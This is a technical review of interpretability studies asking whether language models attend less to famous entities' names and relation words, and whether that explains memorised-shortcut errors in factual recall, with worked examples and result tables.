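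More importantly, a model can have similar activations for two questions without confusing the facts. The vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, for example, have a cosine similarity of $99/101$, or 0.98, but the sign of the second number distinguishes them. A later layer could use that number to select the director for one question and the screenwriter for the other. Five of the seven relations usually have a person as their answer, so activations near the output may also be similar because the model is about to produce a name.

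Wrong answers would be more direct evidence. Bajpai and colleagues could count how often the model names a film's director when asked for its screenwriter, leaving out films where one person did both jobs. They could then check whether the model makes this mistake more often for popular films, and whether the activations are especially similar when it does.

### Attention to relation words by popularity

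None of the attention studies discussed so far reports separately how attention to relation words changes with the subject's popularity. Chughtai and colleagues analyze relation words separately, but they don't measure popularity, and their subjects are mostly famous, like the Eiffel Tower and Tom Brady.

Bajpai and colleagues could get the first result by splitting each of their existing curves into one for the subject and one for the relation. If only the subject's curve is lower for questions about popular entities, the attention gap is not evidence that models neglect the relation. If the relation's curve is lower, the next step is to block attention to the relation words along every route, including from the subject's tokens and the solved examples. If a model neglects the relation for popular entities, blocking should reduce its accuracy less on questions about them than on questions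 about rare ones.

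## How training on frequent and rare facts changes attention to the subject

An entity's popularity isn't written in the prompt, so it can affect attention only through what the model learned in training. If frequent exposure weakens attention to a name, that attention should fall during training as the name appears more times. Nobody seems to have tracked this directly. The closest studies either follow attention to names in general as a model trains or compare models trained on well-known facts with models trained on obscure ones.

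### Models learn relations before subjects

Early in training, a model may answer from the relation alone. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved this in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* for a very simple model with one attention layer, which has to pick out a subject and a relation from among irrelevant tokens. At first only the parameters for the relation tokens grow, and the rest stay close to zero. If the model were asked for the capital of France at this stage, it would name the capital of a random country.

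They also trained this model on 16 subjects and 4 relations, with 8 possible answers per relation. At first it guessed among all the answers. Then for a while it did no better than a random guess among the 8 answers that fit the relation, and it learned to use the subject only later. A version with ordinary softmax attention went through a similar stage.

A likely reason for this order is that each relation appears in a quarter of the questions and each subject in only a sixteenth, so the model gets more practice with relations. If so, the model might learn a very common subject sooner than the others. The proof doesn't cover that case, because it assumes all questions are equally common. It also requires many more subjects than relations, with at least 128 subjects for these settings, although the stage appeared with 16.

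Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found the same order in a more realistic model with 8 layers and 44 million parameters. They trained it on invented biographies, by default of 64,000 people, with six facts about each. The model soon learned which answers were common for each type of fact, then made no visible progress for a long time before it learned about individuals. When it was about to produce a fact, its attention to the person's name started low and rose throughout this plateau.

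To test whether attention mattered, the researchers restarted training from scratch using attention weights from a snapshot of an earlier run. With weights from after the plateau, the plateau disappeared. With weights from step 500 or 1,000, when the earlier model attended mostly to the words for the type of fact, learning was slower than with weights from an untrained model. This is decent causal evidence that learned attention helps a model acquire facts, although they replaced all the attention weights, not only those on names.

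The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues made a person's frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, where $i$ is the person's rank, and got the shortest plateaus with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the 1,000th. They think the model develops its mechanism for recall on the common people and then applies it to everyone else. If so, frequent exposure to some names would strengthen attention to names in general, not just famous ones. Their attention curves can't show whether the effect is general or specific to famous names, because they come from a run in which everyone was equally common.

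*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) traced which attention heads contributed to 160 facts in 40 training snapshots and the final version of OLMo-7B, a full-sized open model. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads, which are active on average for more than a tenth of a sentence's tokens, dominated at first. The number of heads active only for the answers to a particular relation grew from 8 to 78, and the number specific to a single fact grew from 11 to 99.

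Hakimi and colleagues found that about 600 heads did little for any of these facts. Those heads would make up most of an average like that of Bajpai and colleagues, which adds to the doubts about averaging over heads. However, Hakimi and colleagues didn't measure attention to the subject or vary popularity.

### Factual salience and attention imbalance

After this first training, called pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it on a much smaller dataset for a task such as answering questions. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) studied how the choice of facts for fine-tuning affects attention to the subject.

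Their theoretical model has one layer with one attention head and reads two tokens. One is the subject $s$, such as "Ireland", and the other is a prompt token $p_r$, which stands for a question about relation $r$ and is new to the model at fine-tuning. The model scores all possible answers with

$$z = A_s\, W_V\,\phi(s) + (1 - A_s)\, W_V\,\phi(p_r)$$

where $A_s$ is the attention weight on the subject, $\phi$ gives each token's fixed vector, and the learned matrix $W_V$ turns a token's vector into scores for the answers. Ghosal and colleagues define the salience of a fact with answer $a$ as

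$$S(s,r,a) = \phi(a)^\top W_V\,\phi(s)$$

A fact's salience is the score that the subject alone gives to the correct answer. If "Ireland" gives Dublin a score of 6, the fact has a salience of 6.

A fact's salience has a proven lower bound that grows in proportion to the number of times the fact appears in the pretraining data. The bound holds only if the subject doesn't appear too often with other facts. If a famous film's screenwriter is seldom mentioned, the fact of who wrote the film could therefore have low salience.

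A fact can be stored in $W_V$ and still not reach the output. Ghosal and colleagues call the cause attention imbalance: the model attends so much to the prompt token that the subject has too little influence. In their construction, the model gets a fact wrong when

$$A_s \le \frac{d}{S(s,r,a)}$$

for some constant $d$. If $d$ is 0.6, a fact with a salience of 6 is lost only when the subject's weight falls to 0.1, but a fact with a salience of 2 is already lost at 0.3. A weight of 0.2 would be enough for the well-known fact and too little for the obscure one. In this model a famous name needs less attention, which doesn't mean that it gets less.

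### How obscure facts lower attention to every subject

During fine-tuning, attention shifts towards whichever token is more useful for the correct answer. Ghosal and colleagues measure usefulness with

$$s_{\text{rel}} = (\phi(a) - f)^\top W_V\,\phi(s), \qquad p_{\text{rel}} = (\phi(a) - f)^\top W_V\,\phi(p_r)$$

where $f$ contains the model's current probabilities for the answers. Attention to the subject rises if $s_{\text{rel}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{rel}}$ and falls if it is smaller.

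Suppose the question is about a person's occupation and the only possible answers are "actor" and "politician". Each quantity is then the probability of the wrong answer times the lead that the token gives the right one. The prompt token gives "actor" a lead of 1 point because actors are common in the data. A famous actor's name gives it a lead of 5 points, and an obscure actor's name gives it a lead of 0.2.

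If both tokens have equal weight, the model gives "actor" a probability of 0.95 for the famous person and 0.65 for the obscure one. Attention to the subject rises for the famous person, where the difference $s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}}$ is about 0.19, and falls for the obscure person, where it is about −0.28.

Part of this change affects the prompt token's own attention score, which is the same for every question about occupations. Training on obscure actors therefore lowers attention to all subjects, including famous ones. The model loses the least salient facts first.

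### Results in larger models

To test this in real models, Ghosal and colleagues took PopQA questions whose answers were the USA, soccer or actor and split them into a popular half and an obscure half. The popular half included Vanessa Angel, whose page had 157,667 views, and the obscure half included Edwin Wallock, whose page had 68. Both halves had the same answers, but the test questions had different ones, so a model that had only learned to reply "actor" would fail.

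Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the popular half and 37.4% after training on the obscure half. It was about equal on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap widened as less popular questions were included, as the theory predicts. Training on the obscure half was still much better than no fine-tuning, which gave 20.1%.

On average over the test questions, Llama-7B also attended more to the subject after training on the popular half. This matches the theory, but Ghosal and colleagues didn't block or restore that attention to test whether it caused the gap in accuracy.

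The pattern in accuracy also appeared in history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The model's own loss on each question was used to measure the question's familiarity.

| Fine-tuning questions | Llama-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| More familiar | 61.4% | 68.7% |
| Less familiar | 55.6% | 59.4% |
| All | 58.8% | 67.4% |

On PopQA and another set of entity questions, models trained on a random half of the facts did only slightly worse than models trained on the popular half. Including a few well-known facts in training seems to prevent most of the damage from rare ones.

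The pooled score of Bajpai and colleagues could miss this kind of neglect. If the weight on the subject falls from 0.09 to 0.04 while the weight on the relation word rises from 0.06 to 0.11, their score rises from 0.09 to 0.11.

### Training on unknown facts

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied facts that were new to the model rather than rare. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on biographies of 2,000 of these people, leaving the other 1,000 unknown to it. They used half of the 2,000 for fine-tuning and half for testing.

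The researchers fine-tuned the comparison model on questions about known people. In each variant, they replaced the questions about one attribute with questions about unknown people. The test questions about invented people covered only those the model had read about, so lower accuracy means it had become worse at recalling facts from its earlier training. The last column gives accuracy on real facts from Wikidata, which was 19.9% for the comparison model.

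| Attribute with unknown facts | Accuracy on that attribute, known facts only | Accuracy on that attribute, unknown facts | Accuracy on Wikidata questions, unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

Dang and colleagues measured attention to the person's name as the model produced the first token of the fact. It was highest in layers 12 to 24 of 28, so they averaged over those layers. As they raised the share of unknown facts, attention to the name gradually fell and errors increased. They plot the decline but don't state its size in the main text. Both effects were stronger when no known facts about the same attribute remained in the training data. They found the same trends with real facts from four Wikidata relations, including capital and occupation.

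To test whether the change in attention causes the errors, they penalised changes in the attention layers' output during fine-tuning. This substantially reduced errors on the affected attribute and on the Wikidata questions. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to names fell further than it did without the penalty, so the attention weight on names can't explain the improvement by itself. The penalty also restricts the content that attention passes on, and these runs made up to ten passes through the data instead of three.

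The same penalty gave a clearer result when all the training facts were known. Attention to names was 9.21% lower and accuracy 3.67% lower than after normal training on known facts. This suggests that normal training on known facts raises attention to names, whereas we would expect it to lower attention if familiarity had a weakening effect.

### Adding known facts at the end

Dang and colleagues undid much of the damage with a method they call KnownPatch, which trains the model on unknown facts first and adds a small set of known facts at the end. When known facts made up 20% of the training data, accuracy on the four attributes came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on the Wikidata questions slightly exceeded it. Attention to names also recovered. Shuffling the same facts together worked less well than training on them in order, and the difference was substantial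 even with 5% known facts.

The method also helped with attributes that the added facts didn't cover. This suggests that the known facts restored the model's general tendency to use the name, rather than just strengthening its recall of particular facts. The comparison with shuffled data shows that the order matters, but it doesn't show that attention is the reason.

How far the damage spread depended more on the wording of questions than on their meaning. After training on unknown people, performance fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording. This fits Ghosal and colleagues' theory that the damage spreads through the prompt token that questions share.

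### When attention stays stable

Zucchet and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on new people. Its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, although its attention to names hardly changed. They reproduced the collapse in a small network without attention, so they attribute it mainly to new facts overwriting old ones in the feed-forward networks.

Zucchet and colleagues' model is much smaller than Dang and colleagues', which may explain the difference. The format of the training text is another plausible reason. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned on the same kind of biographies they used in pretraining, so their model had already learned which words to attend to. In the other two studies, the models had to learn to answer questions, and in Ghosal and colleagues' theory the imbalance arises at the new prompt token. Fine-tuning Zucchet and colleagues' model on questions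 instead of biographies would test whether the format contributes to the difference.

Fine-tuning on rare facts that the model has already seen seems less harmful than fine-tuning on unknown ones. In another run, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on 8,000 "celebrities" and 120,000 other people, with each celebrity appearing eight times as often. Fine-tuning on the less common people raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%, without a sudden collapse.

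### Whether very high frequency lowers attention again

Where these studies find that models neglect the subject, the cause is training on rare or unknown facts, not heavy exposure. However, they compare differently trained models, while Bajpai and colleagues compared popular and rare entities within the same model. Training on obscure facts can reduce attention to all names and still leave famous names with at least as much attention as rare ones. Fine-tuning is also unlikely to have caused the gap that Bajpai and colleagues found, because they describe the same pattern in base and chat models.

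Under the theory of Ghosal and colleagues, attention to a frequent name should rise during training and then level off. Each helpful update raises the trained subject's attention score and lowers the prompt token's score by the same amount, so the trained subject gains twice as much relative to the prompt token as other subjects do. The updates shrink as the model becomes certain of the answer. In the example of the famous actor, the difference between the two relevances is 0.19 when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, but only 0.004 at 0.999.

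Nothing in this calculation would make attention fall again. But a one-layer model can't show whether later heads attend less to a name once the answer has emerged.

Dang and colleagues' data would allow an easy first test, because the people in their test set had between 5 and 50 biographies each. But that range is tiny compared with the difference in how often Ireland and an obscure village appear in real training text.

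OLMo would be better suited because its developers have published the training text and the snapshots. Researchers could count how often each name appears before a given snapshot, then follow attention to it as the count grows. They would need to track many heads, since the sets of fact-specific heads in the last snapshot and the final model overlapped by only about 20%. If attention to a name fell after many thousands of mentions while the answers stayed correct, that would mean very high frequency lowers attention without harming recall.

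## Whether low attention explains reliance on memorised shortcuts

Even if language models pay less attention to famous names, their answers about famous entities need not be memorised shortcuts. Bajpai and colleagues' interpretation holds only if fame lowers attention to the subject and relation words, the lower attention makes the model lose information, and that loss makes the model more likely to use a memorised shortcut. A memorised shortcut is an answer that a model produces from a learned association without using all the words that determine the correct answer. The expected attention pattern therefore depends on which words the model doesn't use.

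### Four kinds of shortcut

In a relation guess, the model answers without using the subject. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because its training text often links "was born in" with that city. In a name guess, the model uses only the form of the name, as when it gives South Korea as Kye Ji-Su's country of citizenship because the name looks Korean.

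In a subject association, the model draws on what it has learned about the subject but neglects the relation. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* gives the example of a model that names Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, a city that often appears near his name. Finally, in a prompt override, the model gives a memorised answer instead of the one in the prompt. For example, a model told that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital still answers "Warsaw".

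| Shortcut | Expected attention to the subject | What the model neglects |
|---|---|---|
| Relation guess | Low | The subject |
| Name guess | Enough to read the form of the name | Facts about this particular entity |
| Subject association | High | Some or all of the relation |
| Prompt override | High | A statement in the prompt |

These are expectations, not findings. Low attention to the subject is clearly expected only when the model guesses from the relation alone. This shortcut has the least to do with fame, since the model would give the same answer for any subject. If a subject association comes with low attention to any part of the question, that part should be the relation.

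### Exact recall, heuristics and guesswork

When a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", the answer may come from a stored fact about her birthplace or only from her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova and colleagues developed the PRISM method to separate such cases and applied it to GPT-2 XL and two Llama-2 models.

They counted a prediction as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. They defined guesswork as an answer of the right type, such as a city, that appeared for only one paraphrase. To collect examples of heuristics, they invented people who can't have been in the model's training data and kept the confident answers that matched a surface clue in the name or the prompt. For exact recall, they kept confident, correct answers about real subjects where they found no such clue and judged from page views that the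 model had probably memorised the fact.

They then blocked attention from the final position in GPT-2 XL, in nine neighbouring layers at a time. The table shows roughly how far the probability of the model's answer fell. The last row is a baseline, using ordinary text that doesn't ask for a fact.

| Type of prediction | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
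| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | About 0% | 20% |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |

Exact recall depends most on attention to the subject, even though page views were one of the criteria for including a fact. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models answer from memory by attending less to the subject.

Saynova and colleagues also looked at the two kinds of heuristics separately. For relation guesses, blocking the name made the model's answer more probable, as we would expect if the answer doesn't depend on the name. For name guesses, blocking the name made the answer only slightly less probable, which is more surprising. Perhaps information about the apparent nationality had already passed to the later words from the name, which comes first in all these prompts. Saynova and colleagues think these small effects need more analysis.

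The heuristics examples use invented people, so they can't show how often models take shortcuts with famous ones. In a separate check, Saynova and colleagues looked for surface clues in 1,209 statements, which they describe as the basis of earlier work on recall, including that of Geva and colleagues. They found possible clues in 338 of the 816 statements with more than 1,000 page views (41%) and in 172 of the roughly 365 with fewer (47%). Possible clues were therefore no more common for the better-known subjects, though the presence of a clue doesn't prove that the model used it.

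### Errors that depend on the subject

The most direct test of whether low attention explains shortcuts comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, which sorts a model's errors by how much they depend on the subject. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 unfinished statements built from Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how far the probabilities for the next token shifted. Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

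$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

$P$ contains the original probabilities, $Q$ those after blocking, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose only two answers are possible and the model gives the first a probability of 0.9. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.01 if blocking lowers this probability to 0.8, and 0.28 if blocking lowers it to 0.2.

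The researchers call an error associated if its shift is above the average shift for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. An associated error is a good candidate for a subject association, while relation guesses should mostly be unassociated.

The mix changes greatly with the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views:

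| Popularity group | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The model makes more associated errors, the kind that worries Bajpai and colleagues, when subjects are more famous. These make up about 1% of all errors in the least famous group and 29% in the most famous. But the model also uses its knowledge of famous subjects successfully far more often. The most famous group has about 27 associated errors for every 100 correct answers, and the least famous has about 20, though the second figure is very rough because it comes from percentages as small as 1%.

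A model seems to draw on the subject as strongly when it makes an associated error, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago, as when it answers correctly. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, the subject's contribution to the final position was about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, and consistently smaller for unassociated errors.

The researchers also trained classifiers to tell correct answers from errors. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3-8B, where 0.5 is chance.

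| Information given to the classifier | Correct against associated | Correct against unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights on the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Vector at the final position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Attention weights hardly separate associated errors from correct answers, although they should if low attention to the subject caused those errors. The result for Mistral-7B is the same (0.58). The vector at the final position separates them a little better, so some trace of the error may exist, but not enough for a reliable detector.

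This also helps explain why Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that attention to the name predicts correct answers fairly well. In Llama-3-8B, 84% of errors were unassociated. A predictor that recognised only those errors would still score well on a typical mixture.

The difference matters for attempts to train models to decline questions they would get wrong. Llama-3-8B declined 82% of new questions of the same kind after training on unassociated errors, but only 33% after training on associated errors. The model trained on unassociated errors also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

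### How far the sorting is circular

Part of this result follows from the method. The researchers define associated errors as those that change a lot when they block attention to the subject, so we would expect the subject to contribute strongly to them. They acknowledge this, and point out that corrupting the subject's vectors or the vector at the final position gave similar results. This gives the result some support, but corrupting the subject's vectors removes much the same information as blocking attention to them, so those two tests aren't independent.

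The length of the subject's vector is a better check because measuring it requires no intervention. The vector was about as long for associated errors as for correct answers in every layer, but about 5% shorter for unassociated errors in layers 10 to 15. This difference is small but suggests the same conclusion.

The threshold is the average dependence on the subject among correct answers. Many correct answers must fall below it, so an error can depend on the subject as much as an ordinary correct answer does and still count as unassociated. A lower threshold would count some of these errors as associated, so the 14% for the most popular group is probably a conservative estimate of how many answers are wrong because of an association with the subject.

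Even if the sorting of errors is circular, the evidence still counts against the claim that low attention to the subject causes these errors. The sorting may guarantee that associated errors depend heavily on the subject, but it doesn't guarantee that any such errors occur or that they are more common for more famous subjects.

The researchers blocked only the subject, so they can't say what happens to the relation words, such as whether the model ignored "born" in the Obama example. The model must have used some of the relation, though, because "Chicago" is at least a city, as the prompt required.

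### A shortcut that attracts attention

A model can also take a shortcut because it attends too much to a name. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, created such a case by training a small GPT-2 model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In 0.3% of the training reviews, they inserted the name of a "good" actor, who appeared only in positive reviews, or a "bad" actor, who appeared only in negative ones.

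The model's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% with the original actor's name to 54.3% with the bad actor's name. On negative reviews, it fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the good actor's name. When 1% of the training reviews contained a shortcut, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name.

Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few heads in the last layers. The most important one gave the shortcut name more attention than a random name of the same length, and pushed the prediction further towards the label associated with the actor. To test this mechanism, they gave the model reviews with a random name but copied in what the early feed-forward network and these heads had computed for the bad actor. In positive reviews, the bad actor's name had lowered accuracy by 19.5 percentage points, and copying in these computations reproduced 11 points of that drop.

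The model attends strongly to the name and little to the rest of the review, as we'd expect of a subject association. However, the comparison with factual questions is loose because these shortcuts depend on how well a name predicts a label, not on fame, since the names appeared in very few reviews. A misleading name lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points even when only 80% of the training reviews with that name had the matching label.

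### When memory overrides the prompt

In a prompt override, the model has two possible sources for its answer, so researchers can see which one it uses. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries with the wrong capitals to make almost 63,000 prompts like the one about Poland and London. They ran these prompts on GPT-2 and Pythia models and counted how often each country's name appeared in Pythia's training text.

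The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often the model gave the memorised capital instead of the false one in the prompt, so in this sense well-known countries do make models less responsive to the prompt. The model also gave the memorised capital more often when the false one was a frequent name, like Beijing, than when it was a rare one, like Palikir.

Yu and colleagues identified heads that promote memorised answers by measuring how much each head raised the score of the memorised capital relative to the false one. In Pythia-1.4B, they multiplied the output of one such head, in layer 15, by −0.7. Answers from the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. This change overstates the head's normal effect, because a negative factor reverses the head's contribution instead of just removing it.

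After this intervention, the country's frequency no longer made a difference. But only 4% of answers were still memorised, so frequency could have had little effect anyway. The result is consistent with fame strengthening this head's contribution, but doesn't establish it. Yu and colleagues also didn't report how much attention the head gave to the country's name, so their result doesn't rule out a lower attention weight for famous names.

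The head mostly promotes geographical words, and the same intervention didn't work on a broader set of facts, where the model produced more invalid answers. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, also cite Li and colleagues (2025), who found heads that switched between supporting memory and supporting the prompt when the conflict changed slightly. A single memory head is therefore unlikely to explain prompt overrides in general.

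Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 models, using general word frequencies as a proxy for training frequency. They found a clear frequency effect in 17, including most Pythia models, but not in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. They suggest that models trained on far more text may have learned even rare countries well enough for frequency to stop mattering. Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Qwen3 on a reported 36 trillion. Alternatively, their proxy may be a poor match for Qwen3's training text.

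Unrelated text can also change whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt. When Fouilhé and colleagues put about 128 tokens of unrelated text on plant cells between the false statement and the question, answers from the prompt rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B. In some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the same kind of text reduced answers from the prompt. These differences make it risky to explain prompt overrides by any fixed property of famous names.

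### Whether popular questions are more sensitive to wording

Bajpai and colleagues' own evidence for shortcuts comes from paraphrases. They argue that if a model answers from a memorised association without properly processing the question, its answers may depend on superficial features of the wording. They scored the answers to ten wordings of each question with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and took the standard deviation of the ten scores. For questions about screenwriters, the standard deviation rose with the entity's popularity in all four models shown.

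A model that gets all ten wordings of a question wrong also counts as perfectly consistent. If each answer scores 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0 when no answers are right, 0.3 when one is right and 0.5 when five are. Rare questions could have low variation mainly because the model never answers them correctly. Comparing popular and rare questions with the same average score would remove this problem.

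Bajpai and colleagues also compared the feed-forward networks' internal activations across the ten wordings. In the middle layers, the activations were less similar for popular questions. They take this as a sign that the model retrieves different facts depending on the wording, as they would expect if low attention disrupts retrieval. But they don't check whether the questions with the lowest attention have the most variable activations.

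Timing may explain the result just as well. Answers to popular questions emerge in the middle layers. If the answer has emerged for some wordings by layer 14 but not for others, the activations will differ, even if all the wordings lead to the same answer by the last layer. If no answer to a rare question has begun to emerge by then, the activations should differ less. Bajpai and colleagues themselves found that wording affects the predicted probabilities more as the predictions approach the correct answer.

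The correct token also has a higher final probability for popular questions, which seems to conflict with the claim in the paper's abstract that answers become "increasingly dissimilar and less accurate" as popularity increases.

Newer models seem less sensitive to wording in general. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely follow Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions. They ran 104 tests, covering 13 models with and without reasoning, and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. Neither style was harder overall, but a model could still get different questions right in each.

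Their recall test is more informative here because it requires correct answers to two wordings in each direction. If answers about popular facts were especially sensitive to wording, models should fail the test more often on those facts than on rare ones, but they fail it less often. The result doesn't separate the effect of wording from that of direction, but it is evidence against the idea that fame makes answers unstable.

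When a prompt contradicts a model's memory, its wording can strongly affect which answer the model gives. Fouilhé and colleagues report that the rate of memorised answers from Qwen3-14B differed by up to 95 percentage points between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", though their abstract gives a maximum of 80 points. These results concern a choice between two available answers, one in the prompt and one in memory, and the largest differences come from a model in which the country's frequency had no effect.

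### Whether lower attention loses information

Only one experiment, with Llama-2, supports the first premise, that an entity's fame lowers attention to the subject and relation words. If the premise is true, the next question is whether a lower attention weight means the model has less information to work with.

Researchers began arguing about what attention weights explain before today's language models existed. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that the weights in text classifiers often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance. They could also often replace the weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that a trained model would produce such weights. When they trained models to use different weights, those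 weights were less useful to a simpler model than the original ones. They argued that attention can offer one explanation of a prediction, even if others are possible.

Both positions make it harder to infer from a low attention weight that a model is neglecting a word. If more than one attention pattern can support the same answer, a lower weight on "Ireland" may not affect the answer. Eshuijs and colleagues also cite Bai and colleagues' warning that redundant information can make attention scores misleading when researchers use them to identify shortcuts.

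Blocking experiments show that models need attention to the subject and relation, but these experiments remove that attention completely over several layers. *Paths Not Taken*, for example, blocked it in windows of six layers. Bajpai and colleagues' claim is about a partial reduction, whose effect depends on how much more attention the subject and relation normally get than the model needs.

Suppose two answers compete and the correct answer's logit lead is proportional to the attention on the subject. If attention falls by a third, a lead of 9 becomes 6, and the probability of the correct answer falls only from 0.9999 to 0.998. A lead of 1.5 becomes 1, and the probability falls from 0.82 to 0.73. Lower attention to a famous name therefore probably matters little when the fact is well established. It would matter more for a little-known fact about a famous entity, where the lead may be small.

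### Whether lost information produces shortcuts

When a model loses information about the subject, it naturally guesses from the relation, because that is what remains. Studies of fine-tuning provide some evidence that this happens, but in those studies the loss of attention follows training on obscure or unknown facts. In Llama-3-8B, errors that depend little on the subject fall from 94% of answers to 34% as subjects become more famous. If fame regularly cut off information about the subject, we'd expect more of these errors among popular subjects.

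The errors that become more common as the subject becomes more famous are the associated ones, in which the subject contributes strongly. Low attention to the subject is therefore a poor explanation for the shortcuts most closely tied to fame.

A narrower claim could still be right, that fame lowers attention only to the relation words and so lets the subject's associations determine the answer. The pooled score of Bajpai and colleagues is compatible with this, and the sorting of errors doesn't test it. But a strong subject signal can outweigh the relation even when the model attends to the relation normally, so subject associations aren't evidence that attention fell.

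Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing correct answers and associated errors about the same people. If blocking the relation words changes the prediction much less for the errors, the model used the relation less when it made them. If the change is similar, the model did use the relation, but the subject's association had a stronger influence on the answer.

### Raising attention and measuring accuracy

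The clearest test would be to give the neglected words more attention and see whether the answers improve. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) describes a suitable method called PASTA. It picks out certain words and, in selected heads, divides the weights on all the other words by a constant $e^\delta$ before rescaling the row to sum to 1. If the chosen words start with a total weight of $A_G$, they end up with

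$$A'_G = \frac{A_G}{A_G + (1 - A_G)\,e^{-\delta}}$$

With a starting weight of 0.05 and a constant of 10, the new weight is 0.34. The choice of heads greatly affects performance, so an earlier version of the method searches for heads that work well across several tasks.

*Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* is about questions that come with a background text, and its method aims to highlight the useful passage. Applying the method to "capital" and "Ireland" in a question without such a text would test the claim of Bajpai and colleagues much more directly than comparing attention curves does. None of the studies discussed here reports accuracy for such a test.

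Some studies come close to testing whether low attention explains reliance on memorised shortcuts. Ferrando and colleagues raised attention to names by steering, but the model didn't know the entities, so it had little to retrieve. Dang and colleagues restored both attention and accuracy by further training, which changes much else in the model. Yu and colleagues strengthened the memory head's contribution instead of its attention weights, and the share of answers giving the memorised, true capital rose only from 43% to 50%. They think the feed-forward networks may limit what changes to attention alone can achieve.

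An experiment would need to raise attention to the subject and the relation separately, and to unrelated words as a control. If too little attention to famous subjects causes errors, raising it should correct more of them than the control does. But it could well make associated errors more common, such as answering "Chicago" when asked where Obama was born. Suppose Obama's name adds 3.0 points to Chicago's score and 2.4 to that of Honolulu, his actual birthplace, while "born" adds 0.4 to Honolulu's. Chicago leads by 3.0 to 2.8. Increasing the name's contribution by half widens the lead to 4.5 against 4.0, but doubling the contribution of "born" instead puts Honolulu ahead by 3.2 to 3.0.
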